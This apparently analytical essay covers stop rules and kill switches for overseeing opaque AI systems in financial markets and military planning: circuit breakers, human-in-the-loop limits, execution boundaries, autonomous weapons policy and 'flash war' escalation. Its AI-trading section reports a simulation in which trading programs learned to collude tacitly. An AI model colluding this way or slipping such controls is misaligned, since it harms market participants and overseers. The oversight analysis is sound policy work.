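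The two limits were too close together. When trading resumed after the first pause, a further fall of only about 2 percent would close the market until the next day. Anyone who might need to sell that day had a strong reason to sell immediately, which pushed prices closer to the second limit. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. It resembles the predatory selling that a known stop rule can attract, but it can happen without anyone trying to exploit the rule, because investors who are simply afraid of being unable to sell will behave the same way.

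The American system stops trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 and again after a fall of 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the index reached the first limit on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March but never reached the second. A review by exchanges and other market participants concluded that the system had worked as intended and calmed the market.

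The pauses did not stop prices from falling. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, and on 16 March it finished 12 percent down. The five-second pause of 2010 came during a sudden shortage of buyers, whereas investors in March 2020 had good reason to think that companies were worth less. A pause could not change that, but it could give investors time to assess the news and find money for their lenders.

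The comparison with China cannot isolate the effect of the design, because Chinese investors were also worried about a weakening currency and about large shareholders who would soon be free to sell. Still, the market's rapid fall to the second limit on both days suggests that the design made matters worse.

### AI traders and the human in the loop

All these trading rules apply to orders, however a firm arrives at them. A broker's $50 million limit works the same way if an AI agent chose the trade. Explaining the trade is harder. ESMA says compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how a firm's algorithms work. It infers that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. But its briefing is not binding, and understanding a system in general is much less than being able to explain each trade. The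 EU's AI Act does not currently treat AI trading as a high-risk use.

In *Agents of change*, a speech to a central banking conference in June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She expected that this could change quickly. If many agents respond to the same trigger in the same way, they could worsen a fall in the market, even if each firm has tested its own agent carefully.

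She also thought it was probably unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop, a person who oversees the system's decisions, for everything an agent does. If an agent sends 1,000 orders an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to consider each one, the firm needs more than eight people doing nothing else, and they would probably approve most orders from habit. People can still set the agent's limits and decide whether to restart it.

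Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She posed this as a research question and did not propose a rule. These models might by then be supplying many of the market's buy orders, so switching them all off could leave sellers with nobody to trade with, as happened in individual shares in 2010 when many firms paused at once.

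Some members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of people from finance, technology companies and universities, worried that a kill switch might shut off a faulty system but also block payments across the financial system, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. If a bank's payments stop at noon, the firms waiting for that money may be unable to pay others that afternoon, even if their own systems are working. A kill switch for such a system would need to separate the payments from whatever has failed, or have a backup ready to make them.

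Members disagreed about how new the problem is. Some asked whether AI trading was any riskier than older kinds of algorithmic trading, while others stressed its scale and the potential for an AI system to respond differently to the same input. This variability weakens testing, because a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time. The minutes record the views of individual members, not Bank policy.

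### A four-step response to failure

By June, one of the consortium's working groups had suggested how a firm should respond when an AI system's output no longer matches expectations. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that meeting give four steps:

1. Identify what type of failure has occurred.
2. Detect how it shows up in practice, using signals that people can observe.
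3. Identify the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it.
4. Contain it with controls chosen in advance.

Diagnosing a fault before containing it could repeat Knight's mistake in a fast emergency, so the steps work better as preparation. A firm could decide in advance that an agent that places the same order three times has probably failed, that the order log is enough evidence, and that a program should then block the agent from trading.

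Members also discussed *execution boundaries*, which separate an AI model's reasoning from the actions a system carries out. For example, an agent may use any reasoning to propose a trade, but an ordinary program sends the order only if it is within fixed limits. This is essentially the American market access rule applied inside the firm, and it has the same weakness, since a bad trade within the limits will still go through.

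The firm must also be able to use its controls without asking its supplier. ESMA recommends that contracts for outsourced algorithms give the firm an unconditional ability to suspend trading. Consortium members also noted that suppliers often update their AI models at short notice. A firm may then be running a system it has never tested, even though its own staff have changed nothing.

### Simulated markets with AI traders

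Testing a single agent cannot show how agents will affect one another. The Bank of England is therefore working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a study of agents built on large language models in a simulated financial market. Breeden says the aim is to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding, in which many traders buy or sell together. Researchers can give some agents the same model or instructions and vary them for others, which they could not do in a real market. They could also test possible remedies, including market-wide kill switches.

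An academic simulation has already found a different problem, which is that trading programs can learn to limit competition without communicating or being told to cooperate. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), several programs learned by trial and error to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which gave all of them higher profits. In some versions of the market, when one program traded too heavily and moved the price, the others responded by trading heavily themselves, which removed the gain from trading more.

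These were simple learning programs in a simplified market, so the result does not prove that real AI traders will collude. If they did, the controls in this section would have little effect, because each program would be sending fewer and smaller orders than usual. A regulator would have to compare trading across firms to notice anything wrong. Members of the Bank of England's consortium expect that slow-moving errors that spread among firms may also become apparent only when someone compares one firm with another.

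## How militaries have judged and stopped failing plans

Investors, risk managers and regulators can all measure a trading strategy's results in money. Armed forces have no common unit, so they rely on substitutes such as ships sunk, ground taken or enemy soldiers killed. A substitute that does not track success closely can badly mislead a commander about how a campaign is going.

### Dominant indicators

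In *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997), the political scientist Scott Gartner explains how organisations decide whether a wartime strategy is working. They receive far more information than they can use, so each relies on a few quantitative measures, its *dominant indicators*. It pays most attention to how quickly these change. An organisation may not reconsider its strategy when an indicator is bad but steady, but it does when the indicator suddenly worsens.

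If an army loses 100 vehicles a week for six months, its commanders may come to regard that rate as normal for the campaign. If losses then rise to 110 one week and 160 the next, the commanders will probably ask what has gone wrong, even though those two weeks account for only a small part of the total. A drawdown limit responds instead to the accumulated loss.

Watching for acceleration therefore makes it easy to miss a slow failure. It is also more vulnerable to noise than watching the losses themselves. If weekly losses vary randomly around a constant level with a standard deviation of 10, the week-to-week change has a standard deviation of about 14, and the acceleration, which is the change in that change, has one of almost 25. Gartner describes what organisations do, which is not always what they should do.

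One of his cases is Britain's adoption of convoys in 1917. On 1 February, Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning. According to official British statistics, enemy action destroyed about 369,000 tons of British, Allied and neutral shipping in January, 540,000 in February, 594,000 in March and 881,000 in April. The Admiralty had long resisted grouping merchant ships under naval escort, but agreed to in the last days of April. By November, monthly losses were below 300,000 tons.

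The timing fits Gartner's theory. Losses were already dangerous in February and rose only slightly in March, and the Admiralty changed its policy after the jump in April. But the United States entered the war that month, which promised more escort ships, and the prime minister also wanted convoys. The Admiralty had also thought it would have to protect some 2,500 arrivals a week, a count that included small coastal vessels. Only about 120 to 140 of the arrivals were ocean-going ships, few enough to escort.

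Checking a plan against its own forecasts can mislead, as the German side of the same campaign shows. In December 1916, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff predicted that sinking 600,000 tons a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. By British figures, losses from February to June averaged about 660,000 tons a month. A German overseer comparing monthly sinkings with the forecast would have found the plan on schedule, yet Britain kept fighting and the campaign helped bring the United States into the war.

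The sinkings were a means to an end. Holtzendorff had assumed that Britain could not adapt to them, and counting sunken ships could not test that assumption. A commander who asks an opaque planning system to forecast the tenth day should therefore ask what the enemy will be doing by then, as well as what friendly forces will have achieved.

### Body counts in Vietnam

Half a century later, American commanders in Vietnam had an enormous amount of data, but the historian Gregory Daddis argues in *No Sure Victory* (2011) that the US Army never worked out which of its many measures showed real progress. The best known was the *body count*, the number of enemy soldiers that units reported killed. It mattered because the strategy of attrition aimed to reach a *crossover point*, where the enemy was losing soldiers faster than it could replace them.

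A modest counting error can reverse the conclusion. If an enemy force reportedly loses 8,000 soldiers a month and recruits 7,000, it appears to shrink by 12,000 a year. But if the reports exaggerate losses by a fifth, the true figure is about 6,700 a month and the force is growing. In April 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, told President Johnson that his forces seemed to have reached the crossover point, where enemy losses exceed replacements, outside the two northernmost provinces. Nine months later, in the Tet offensive, the enemy attacked more than a hundred towns and cities.

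Officers had reason to exaggerate, because their superiors judged them partly by the count. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61 percent of those who replied said the count was often inflated. Soldiers could also inflate it by counting dead civilians. In Operation Speedy Express, which began in December 1968, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy killed but only 748 captured weapons, or about one weapon for every 15 bodies. An internal army inquiry later estimated that there might have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

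Even an accurate count of enemy dead would have been a poor guide to success. Pentagon analysts pointed out in 1967 that the enemy started most of the fighting, so it could reduce its losses by fighting less often. A month with few enemy deaths could mean the enemy was exhausted or resting before an offensive.

Gartner also argues that different parts of a government may watch different indicators and disagree about whether a strategy is succeeding. One of his cases is the American decision to de-escalate after the Tet Offensive of early 1968. The American command claimed more than 30,000 enemy dead in the first two weeks, which looked like a great victory by its usual measure. But the offensive looked like a disaster to anyone in Washington who was watching American losses, because 543 Americans died in a single week in February.

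Ben Connable's study for the research organisation RAND, *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), covers Vietnam and Afghanistan. It finds that headquarters are poorly placed to assess a counterinsurgency from aggregated figures, because the same figure can mean different things in different places. If attacks in a district fall from 40 a month to 5, the government may have secured it, or the insurgents may control it so completely that they have nobody left to attack. A headquarters that averages the two kinds of district will report progress in both.

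Connable recommends that each level of command write an assessment explaining its figures in their local context. This would help a commander understand why attacks have fallen. But it would not remove the incentive to exaggerate, since an officer who would inflate a body count can also write an optimistic report.

### Why a losing leader may fight on

Even an accurate assessment may not stop a war, because the person who receives it may have a personal reason to continue. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) model the relationship between a head of state and the public. The leader knows much more than the public about a foreign intervention, so the public has difficulty ensuring that the leader acts as it would wish. The argument for *gambling for resurrection* runs roughly as follows:

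1. The public sees whether a war is won or lost but cannot tell whether a defeat was due to bad judgment or bad luck.
2. To discourage reckless wars, it removes leaders who lose.
3. The war goes badly, and the leader privately learns that the chance of winning is now small.
4. Making peace now counts as losing, so the leader would be removed.
5. Fighting on offers some chance of victory and of staying in office. If it fails, the leader is removed anyway.
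6. The leader therefore fights on, even if the country would be better off with peace.

Suppose a country would lose 20 units by making peace now, lose 40 if defeated later, and gain 10 if it won. With a 20 percent chance of winning, fighting on has an expected loss of 30, so the country should make peace unless its chance of winning rises above 40 percent. A leader who will stay in office only if the country wins, and who cares about nothing else, will continue at any chance above zero. Even a leader who gives full weight to the country's extra expected loss of 10 will continue if staying in office is worth more than 50 to him, because a 20 percent chance of staying is then worth more than 10.

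A fund manager who must win back his losses by the end of the year has the same incentive. The public could remove leaders' incentive by promising to forgive defeats, but leaders would then have less to fear from starting a hopeless war.

Later research supports part of this argument and complicates the rest. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans combined statistics on past wars with case studies of four countries in the First World War. He found that leaders' decisions about whether to end a war depend heavily on what would happen to them after losing office. A defeated democratic leader can usually retire safely, and a sufficiently repressive dictator may survive a defeat. Leaders of regimes in between, such as imperial Germany in his account, risk exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat. They therefore have little to lose by risking a catastrophic one, which is how Goemans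 explains Germany's persistence with ambitious war aims.

Sarah Croco found in 2011 that leaders who shared responsibility for their country's involvement in a war were more likely to be punished for failing to win it than leaders who had inherited the war. A successor therefore risks less by making peace sooner. If officers behave similarly, the officer who adopted an opaque plan may be the wrong person to decide whether to halt it.

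In a 2003 study, Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start international crises. Downs and Rocke's model, however, concerns a leader who is already losing a conflict. It is hard to test directly because leaders may carry on whether they privately expect defeat or victory, and researchers rarely know what odds they had in mind.

### Six helicopters in the Iranian desert

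Planners can limit this kind of pressure by agreeing on a stopping condition before an operation begins. The planners of the American attempt to rescue 53 hostages from Iran in April 1980 did this. Eight helicopters were to fly from an aircraft carrier to a site in the desert, refuel from transport planes and carry an assault team towards Tehran. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation*, the plan required at least six working helicopters at the refuelling site.

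Three of the eight helicopters broke down. One crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning of a damaged rotor blade, another turned back in a dust cloud with faulty instruments, and a third reached the site with a failed hydraulic system. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *After Action Report*, the commander at the site radioed the task force commander, who told Washington that he intended to abort. President Carter agreed. Participants later recalled that the task force commander had asked whether the team could go on with five helicopters, and that the assault team's leader, Charles Beckwith, had refused.

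The rule worked as intended. It depended on a number that anyone at the site could check, so nobody had to estimate the chance of a successful rescue at two in the morning while the President waited for an answer. It could show that the plan had lost something it needed, but not whether the plan was succeeding. The planners knew what the plan needed because they had worked out how many people and how much equipment the helicopters had to carry. An overseer can apply such a rule to an opaque plan only after finding out what the plan needs.

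The withdrawal was deadlier than any earlier part of the mission. The remaining helicopters needed fuel for the flight back. As one pilot moved his helicopter to make room for another to refuel, it struck a transport plane, and eight men died. After the decision to abort, the force was still on the ground in a hostile country at night, among running engines and blowing dust, and it had to carry out another dangerous operation to reach safety.

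A review group led by Admiral James Holloway investigated the failed rescue mission for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. *‘Bad luck’ foiled rescue attempt*, a newspaper report from that August held by Papers Past, says the group found no evidence of culpable neglect or incompetence and thought the mission had had a good chance of success. But the group did criticise the planning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hostage-rescue mission's weak link* reports that the group blamed too few helicopters and too little weather reconnaissance, and traced both mainly to excessive secrecy.

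The group thought that planners without such constraints would have asked for at least ten helicopters. If each has an 80 percent chance of arriving in working order, and breakdowns are independent, the chance that at least six arrive in working order is 80 percent with eight helicopters and 97 percent with ten. These figures are too optimistic if the helicopters meet a dust cloud, which can disable several at once. Still, two more helicopters would have made it much less likely that a few ordinary breakdowns would end the mission.

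Secrecy also affected one crew's decision to turn back. The helicopters kept radio silence, so the pilot with the faulty instruments did not know that the weather was clear at the refuelling site. According to the review, he would have continued if he had known. Turning back was a reasonable way to protect his crew, but it used up part of the mission's small reserve of helicopters.

### Patriot batteries on standby

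In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces changed how they operated the Patriot missile system after it made a fatal mistake, but it made another less than two weeks later. The Patriot shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles from the ground. Crews may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so they can let the system fire automatically.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile aimed at its radar and shot it down, killing both men on board. A British inquiry listed several causes, including overly broad criteria for identifying such missiles and a probable fault in the signal that should have marked the Tornado as friendly. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which made it harder to check the target with other units.

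In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes what followed. Commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could still misidentify objects the radar tracked, but no missile could launch until someone made the launchers ready.

On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently as a precaution. But the system was still set to fire automatically, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. Its missiles hit an American Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

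While the launchers were on standby, people had a chance to intervene. But standby did not correct the false tracks or turn off automatic fire, and the crew did not realise that making the launchers ready would amount to an order to shoot. Automation bias probably made this worse. Crews would have needed to practise with each combination of launcher status and automatic fire setting to know what it did.

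The launchers also could not stay on standby for good, because Iraq was firing real missiles. A later inquiry by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared about 41,000 allied flights with nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots engaged. With those numbers, even a system that misidentifies only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false.

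### The American rule on deactivating weapons

The main American policy on such systems is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers both semi-autonomous weapons and *autonomous weapons*, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. An engagement must stay within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot keep to those limits, it must end the engagement or request operator input before continuing.

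A commander might send out a weapon to search a 10-kilometre square for 30 minutes. If it has found no target by then, it must stop searching unless it is authorised to continue. This works like a position limit in trading.

The directive also requires that operators have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, and clear information about its status. For weapons that use AI, it adds the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It does not say how much unintended behaviour should lead an operator to stop a weapon, or how quickly the operator must act. The requirement also gives no reason to stop a weapon that is carrying out its instructions perfectly in a failing campaign.

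Someone also has to monitor the system while it is in use. In October 2026, the GAO, Congress's audit office, published a review of ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would do this continuously. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. The division that helps Pentagon staff understand the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

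The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November.

### The UN talks

Countries have not agreed on a treaty for autonomous weapons. They are holding talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that, before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible text but not on whether it should be binding. In 2023 the group endorsed limits on a weapon's targets, how long it operates and the area it covers, much like the limits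 in the American directive.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

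### Weapons, not plans

The UN talks concern only weapons, and the American directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A program that recommends a three-week campaign to a human staff would fall outside both, even if the staff followed the recommendation and sent thousands of soldiers into battle. The weapons used in the campaign would still have to comply, but nobody would have to set a condition for abandoning the plan.

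The older law of war covers part of this gap. Under the 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This applies however the attack was planned. But the rule protects civilians from unlawful attacks, and does not require a commander to stop a lawful plan because it is failing.

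The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 American defence bill would go further by having the Pentagon set or revise guidelines for AI systems that materially influence decisions about using force, including systems for operational planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a big change. He says an ordinary staff has many planners with different expertise who check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision.

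In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version of the bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the outlook as uncertain after an election that gave Democrats control of both chambers from January.

The June memorandum already applies more widely than the directive, since it calls for all AI used in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum also tells agencies to use contracts to ensure that no company can disable or materially change such a system. This protects a commander from a supplier withdrawing a planning tool during an operation, but it also means the supplier could not shut the tool down after finding a dangerous fault, so the armed forces would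 have to do it themselves.

The role of human overseers may be changing too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April. In it, the Pentagon expects a move from humans starting actions to AI systems starting them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the change happens, an attack that now waits for approval would go ahead unless someone stopped it.

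## The conditions that financial stop rules need, tested against war

If attacks go ahead unless someone stops them, the person watching has to know when to step in. Financial overseers try to settle this in advance with a stop rule. Such rules depend on conditions that markets usually provide: frequent results measured in one unit, many small strategies, positions that can be closed at little cost, rivals who can't exploit the rule, and an exchange that can halt trading for everyone. War meets most of these conditions only in part.

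### Frequent, independent results in one unit

A fund can add a gain in oil to a loss in wheat because both are in dollars, and it has a new total every day. A campaign's results come irregularly, and nobody can add captured towns to lost vehicles. The simplest common unit is probably the engagement, which the staff can score as a success or a failure.

Suppose forces following an opaque plan should win 60 percent of their engagements if the plan is sound, but only 50 percent if it is broken. The commander will accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants a 90 percent chance of detecting a broken plan. If the engagements are independent, the commander needs

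n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 1.282 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²

The figures 1.645 and 1.282 are the standard deviations for error rates of 5 and 10 percent. The square roots measure the random variation in a single engagement, first under a sound plan and then under a broken one. The answer is about 210 engagements. Over that many, a sound plan produces 126 victories on average and a broken one 105, and the commander should stop if there are 114 victories or fewer.

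At three engagements a week, this takes 70 weeks. A trading program that makes a thousand independent bets a day produces the same number of results within hours, so detection takes much less time for fast strategies.

The commander can save time by checking after every engagement, using a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in 1943 for wartime problems such as testing munitions. The commander keeps a running total of the evidence and ends the test as soon as either conclusion has strong enough support. With the same error rates, identifying a broken plan takes an average of about 115 engagements, still about nine months. More severe failures can be detected faster. If a broken plan wins only 30 percent of its engagements, even the ordinary test requires just 22.

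The same weather, supplies and enemy reserves affect many real engagements at once, so the engagements are not independent. If each pair has a correlation of 0.05, no number of engagements can carry more information than 20 independent ones, and the commander could never reach the equivalent of 210 independent ones.

Some military activities produce many similar events. A city that faces 100 attacking drones a night has 210 attempted interceptions in just over two nights. A transport command can check whether each of its daily deliveries arrived on time, and a cyber defence team may record thousands of attempted intrusions a day. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that Ukraine's front lines had tens of thousands of drones. A drone unit there could collect 210 results quickly.

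This reply works well for the parts of a campaign, but less well for the whole. Scharre also said that the front lines had hardly moved, partly because drones make it hard to gather troops for an attack. A unit could therefore hit most of its targets for months while the campaign made no progress. Air defence does not always produce enough events either, since the Patriot batteries of 2003 engaged only nine missiles.

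Some predictions have no track record. Scharre gave the example of an AI system that estimates the chance of a surprise attack. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no comparable set of surprise attacks for testing such a system. The Soviet Union had a similar program in the 1980s, VRYAN, which looked for signs of an American attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. Intelligence officers got credit for sending reports, which led them to send worthless ones.

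Commanders can therefore expect useful statistics on whether supplies arrive or interceptors hit their targets, but not equally good ones on whether the plan is winning the war. If an opaque plan needs 300 tonnes of fuel a day and the convoys keep delivering 200, commanders know within days that something the plan depends on has failed.

### Many small strategies

A hedge fund with hundreds of trading teams can close one at little cost overall. It can also try a new strategy with $1 million before giving it $100 million. The small trial is informative because a position one-hundredth the size earns roughly one-hundredth as much, or slightly more, since small orders move prices less.

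Military force does not scale this way. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat in which each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. If both sides fight equally well, the difference between the squares of their numbers stays constant throughout. Suppose 90 tanks attack 60. The difference is 90² − 60², or 4,500, so when the defenders have lost all 60, the attackers still have √4,500, or about 67 tanks.

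A cautious commander might send 30 tanks first to see how they do. In the model, the defenders destroy all 30 and have 52 left. A second group of 30 reduces the defenders to 42, and a third to 30. The attackers have lost all 90 tanks against an enemy they would have beaten in a single attack. Terrain, surprise and morale make real battles much less predictable, but a small trial in war can clearly fail even when the full plan would have worked.

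A better way to keep the stakes small is to limit the objective and attack it with plenty of force. During the Third Battle of Ypres in 1917, the British general Herbert Plumer divided his advance into short steps. Each attack had massive artillery support and aimed to take only a kilometre or two. The troops then dug in, and reserves stood ready for the German counter-attack while the guns moved forward. Three such attacks succeeded between 20 September and 4 October.

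Each step gave the British a natural point to stop. Heavy rain then turned the ground to mud, and attacks on 9 and 12 October failed with heavy losses, but the British commander-in-chief, Douglas Haig, continued the offensive until November. Dividing a campaign into stages makes it easier to stop, but someone still has to decide to do so.

Reserves can also partly substitute for small stakes. A commander who has committed six of nine brigades can use the other three to cover a withdrawal or try something else. The 1980 rescue mission had only two spare helicopters, so the third breakdown ended it. But a reserve does not show whether the plan is working, and it may prolong a failing one if the commander sends fresh brigades into a stalled attack, much as a trader might add money to a losing trade.

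A campaign fought in stages with a large reserve comes reasonably close to meeting this condition, but a plan that depends on one decisive blow does not, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### A safe state at a tolerable cost

Closing a $10 million position in crude oil futures normally takes minutes, may cost a few thousand dollars, and ends the risk of further loss on it, but soldiers who stop attacking are still within range of the enemy.

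Military writers have long regarded retreat as one of the most dangerous parts of a battle. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, wrote in *On War* that the two sides often lose similar numbers while the fighting lasts, and that the loser's worst losses begin with the retreat, when the winner can easily capture guns and exhausted soldiers. The US Army's manual *Tactics* (2001) calls withdrawals inherently dangerous because the force usually has to move away from a stronger enemy. A unit typically leaves some troops in place to keep the enemy occupied while the rest move back, preferably in the dark. The troops left behind must then escape in smaller numbers.

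The more harm a withdrawal would do, the more evidence a commander needs before ordering one. Suppose withdrawing would cause 600 casualties, and continuing with a broken plan would cause 3,000. Leaving aside what a sound plan might achieve, withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance that the plan is broken is more than 600/3,000, or 20 percent. The comparable threshold for disconnecting Knight Capital's router was about 2 percent. If a sound plan would shorten the war and prevent 2,000 casualties, the threshold for withdrawal rises to 52 percent.

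The force could also stop where it is and defend. Clausewitz thought this was possible only up to what he called the *culminating point*. An attacking force usually weakens as it advances, because it leaves garrisons behind and moves further from its supplies. Past the culminating point, it is too weak to hold what it has taken, and the counter-attack is often more powerful than the original attack. The force may therefore have a safe state in the second week but not in the fourth. If an opaque plan depends on capturing fuel along the way, the commander may pass the culminating point without knowing it.

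Commanders can also overestimate the danger of retreat. In 1915 General Charles Monro recommended that the Allies leave Gallipoli, although he expected to lose 30 to 40 percent of the force in the evacuation. The Allies evacuated more than 100,000 men that December and January with hardly any casualties. Troops left in stages at night while the rest kept up normal routines, and some rigged rifles to fire unattended. The evacuation shows how much careful preparation can reduce losses, though one success does not make retreat safe.

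Funds cannot always exit a position cheaply either, as Long-Term Capital Management could not in 1998. The cost of exiting depends heavily on the position's size relative to what others can absorb, so a fund that dominates its markets is more like an army than like a small fund.

Even so, LTCM's lenders wanted an orderly exit because a collapse would have cost them billions, whereas an enemy usually wants a disorderly retreat. An army can hand over a section of the front to a fresh allied unit, but it can't sell it to a neutral party as a fund can sell a position.

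Many military systems can be switched off safely only if someone else also stops, so even software that stops instantly may leave its owner exposed. The 2015 Defense One essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* describes two countries whose automated cyber defences keep attacking each other's networks. Operators on either side could switch theirs off, but the country that stopped first would be very vulnerable if the other carried on.

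### An opponent who cannot exploit the threshold

Predatory trading shows that markets do not fully meet this condition. Still, most traders gain nothing when a particular fund reaches its limit, and few know what that limit is. In war, the enemy usually gains the most from a halt and is constantly looking for ways to cause one.

An enemy can often guess the threshold from past behaviour. In October 1983 a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American service members, and American forces left the city four months later. In October 1993 eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and most American troops had left Somalia by the following March. The United States had not published a limit in either case, but in 1996 Osama bin Laden cited both withdrawals as evidence that it would leave after enough losses.

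The enemy may also want the plan to continue. If an advancing army is heading into a trap, the defenders can give up a few villages each day to keep its progress on schedule. A stop rule based on territory gained would then not trigger, and the army would keep advancing into the trap.

The commander can keep the threshold secret or choose it at random. If the enemy knows that the plan will stop after 600 casualties, it can be certain of a halt by inflicting 600. If the commander instead picks a threshold between 400 and 800, with each number equally likely, the average is still 600, but inflicting 600 casualties gives the enemy only a 50 percent chance of a halt. To be certain of one, the enemy would have to inflict 800, and would probably lose more of its own soldiers.

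Randomness also harms the commander's own side. A low draw may end a sound plan after 400 casualties, and a high one may let a broken plan continue to 800. The families of soldiers who died after the 600th casualty could reasonably ask why a random number had kept the operation going.

Secrecy makes it harder to hold commanders to account, because a commander who carries on after 700 casualties can claim that the limit was 800. To prevent this, the commander could give the number in advance to a superior headquarters or a parliamentary committee. The commander could also publish a *cryptographic hash*, a code that a program computes from the number and a long random string. The enemy could not work out the number from the code, but once the commander released the number and the string, anyone could check that they matched the code.

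These methods allow accountability afterwards, but the public could not object to the limit while the operation was under way. They also become less useful with repetition, because an enemy who has seen several operations stop will begin to infer the range of the limits. And junior officers may need to know the limit to prepare for a halt, so more people could leak it.

An enemy has less reason to trigger a review than an automatic halt, because a review may not end in a halt. But a review also lets commanders persuade themselves to continue, as Haig did. Keeping the measure out of the enemy's control is probably the hardest of the conditions that depend on the commander's own arrangements, because the enemy has some control over any measure that responds to its actions.

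### A third party that can halt both sides

An exchange can stop every trader in a market at once, as in the five-second pause of 2010, and can cancel trades afterwards. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), a summary by the think tank CNAS of an article by Scharre, points out that battlefields have no such protection. Scharre fears a *flash war*, in which opposing automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene.

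Two simple programs can do this. Defense One's essay describes how the price of a textbook about flies exceeded $23.6 million on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's program set its price at 1.27059 times a rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first bookseller's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds.

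Suppose one country's cyber defences answer every attack with 20 percent more force than they received, and the other's with 10 percent less. Each full round multiplies the violence by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, so it doubles in nine rounds. Leaders have nine days to notice the doubling if a round takes a day, but only nine seconds if it takes a second. Whether the conflict grows at all depends on the strength of the responses, not their speed. If the first country answered with only 10 percent more force, each round would multiply the violence by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and the conflict would slowly die out.

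Militaries may adopt faster systems even if they would rather not. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre quoted a former deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, who asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made worse decisions, but faster. Scharre expects the shift to take decades in physical combat, where supplies and distances slow everything down, and thinks the danger will come soonest in cyberspace.

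The evidence for a flash war is still mostly analogy. Warships have had automatic defences since at least the 1980s, and although these have caused fatal accidents, none has started a war. But they have rarely been used in automatic mode, so the absence of a war so far may be weak evidence of what thousands of interacting systems would do.

A human who approves each step may not prevent a flash war. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) describes a fictional war between the United States and China that lasts less than two hours. Each side has an AI adviser that can recommend an attack but cannot order one. After a collision at sea, each adviser treats the other side's precautions as preparations for war. American leaders approve a show of force at 5:15 a.m., and Chinese leaders approve a first strike five minutes later. By 6:24 the two countries have fought a limited nuclear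 war that has killed millions.

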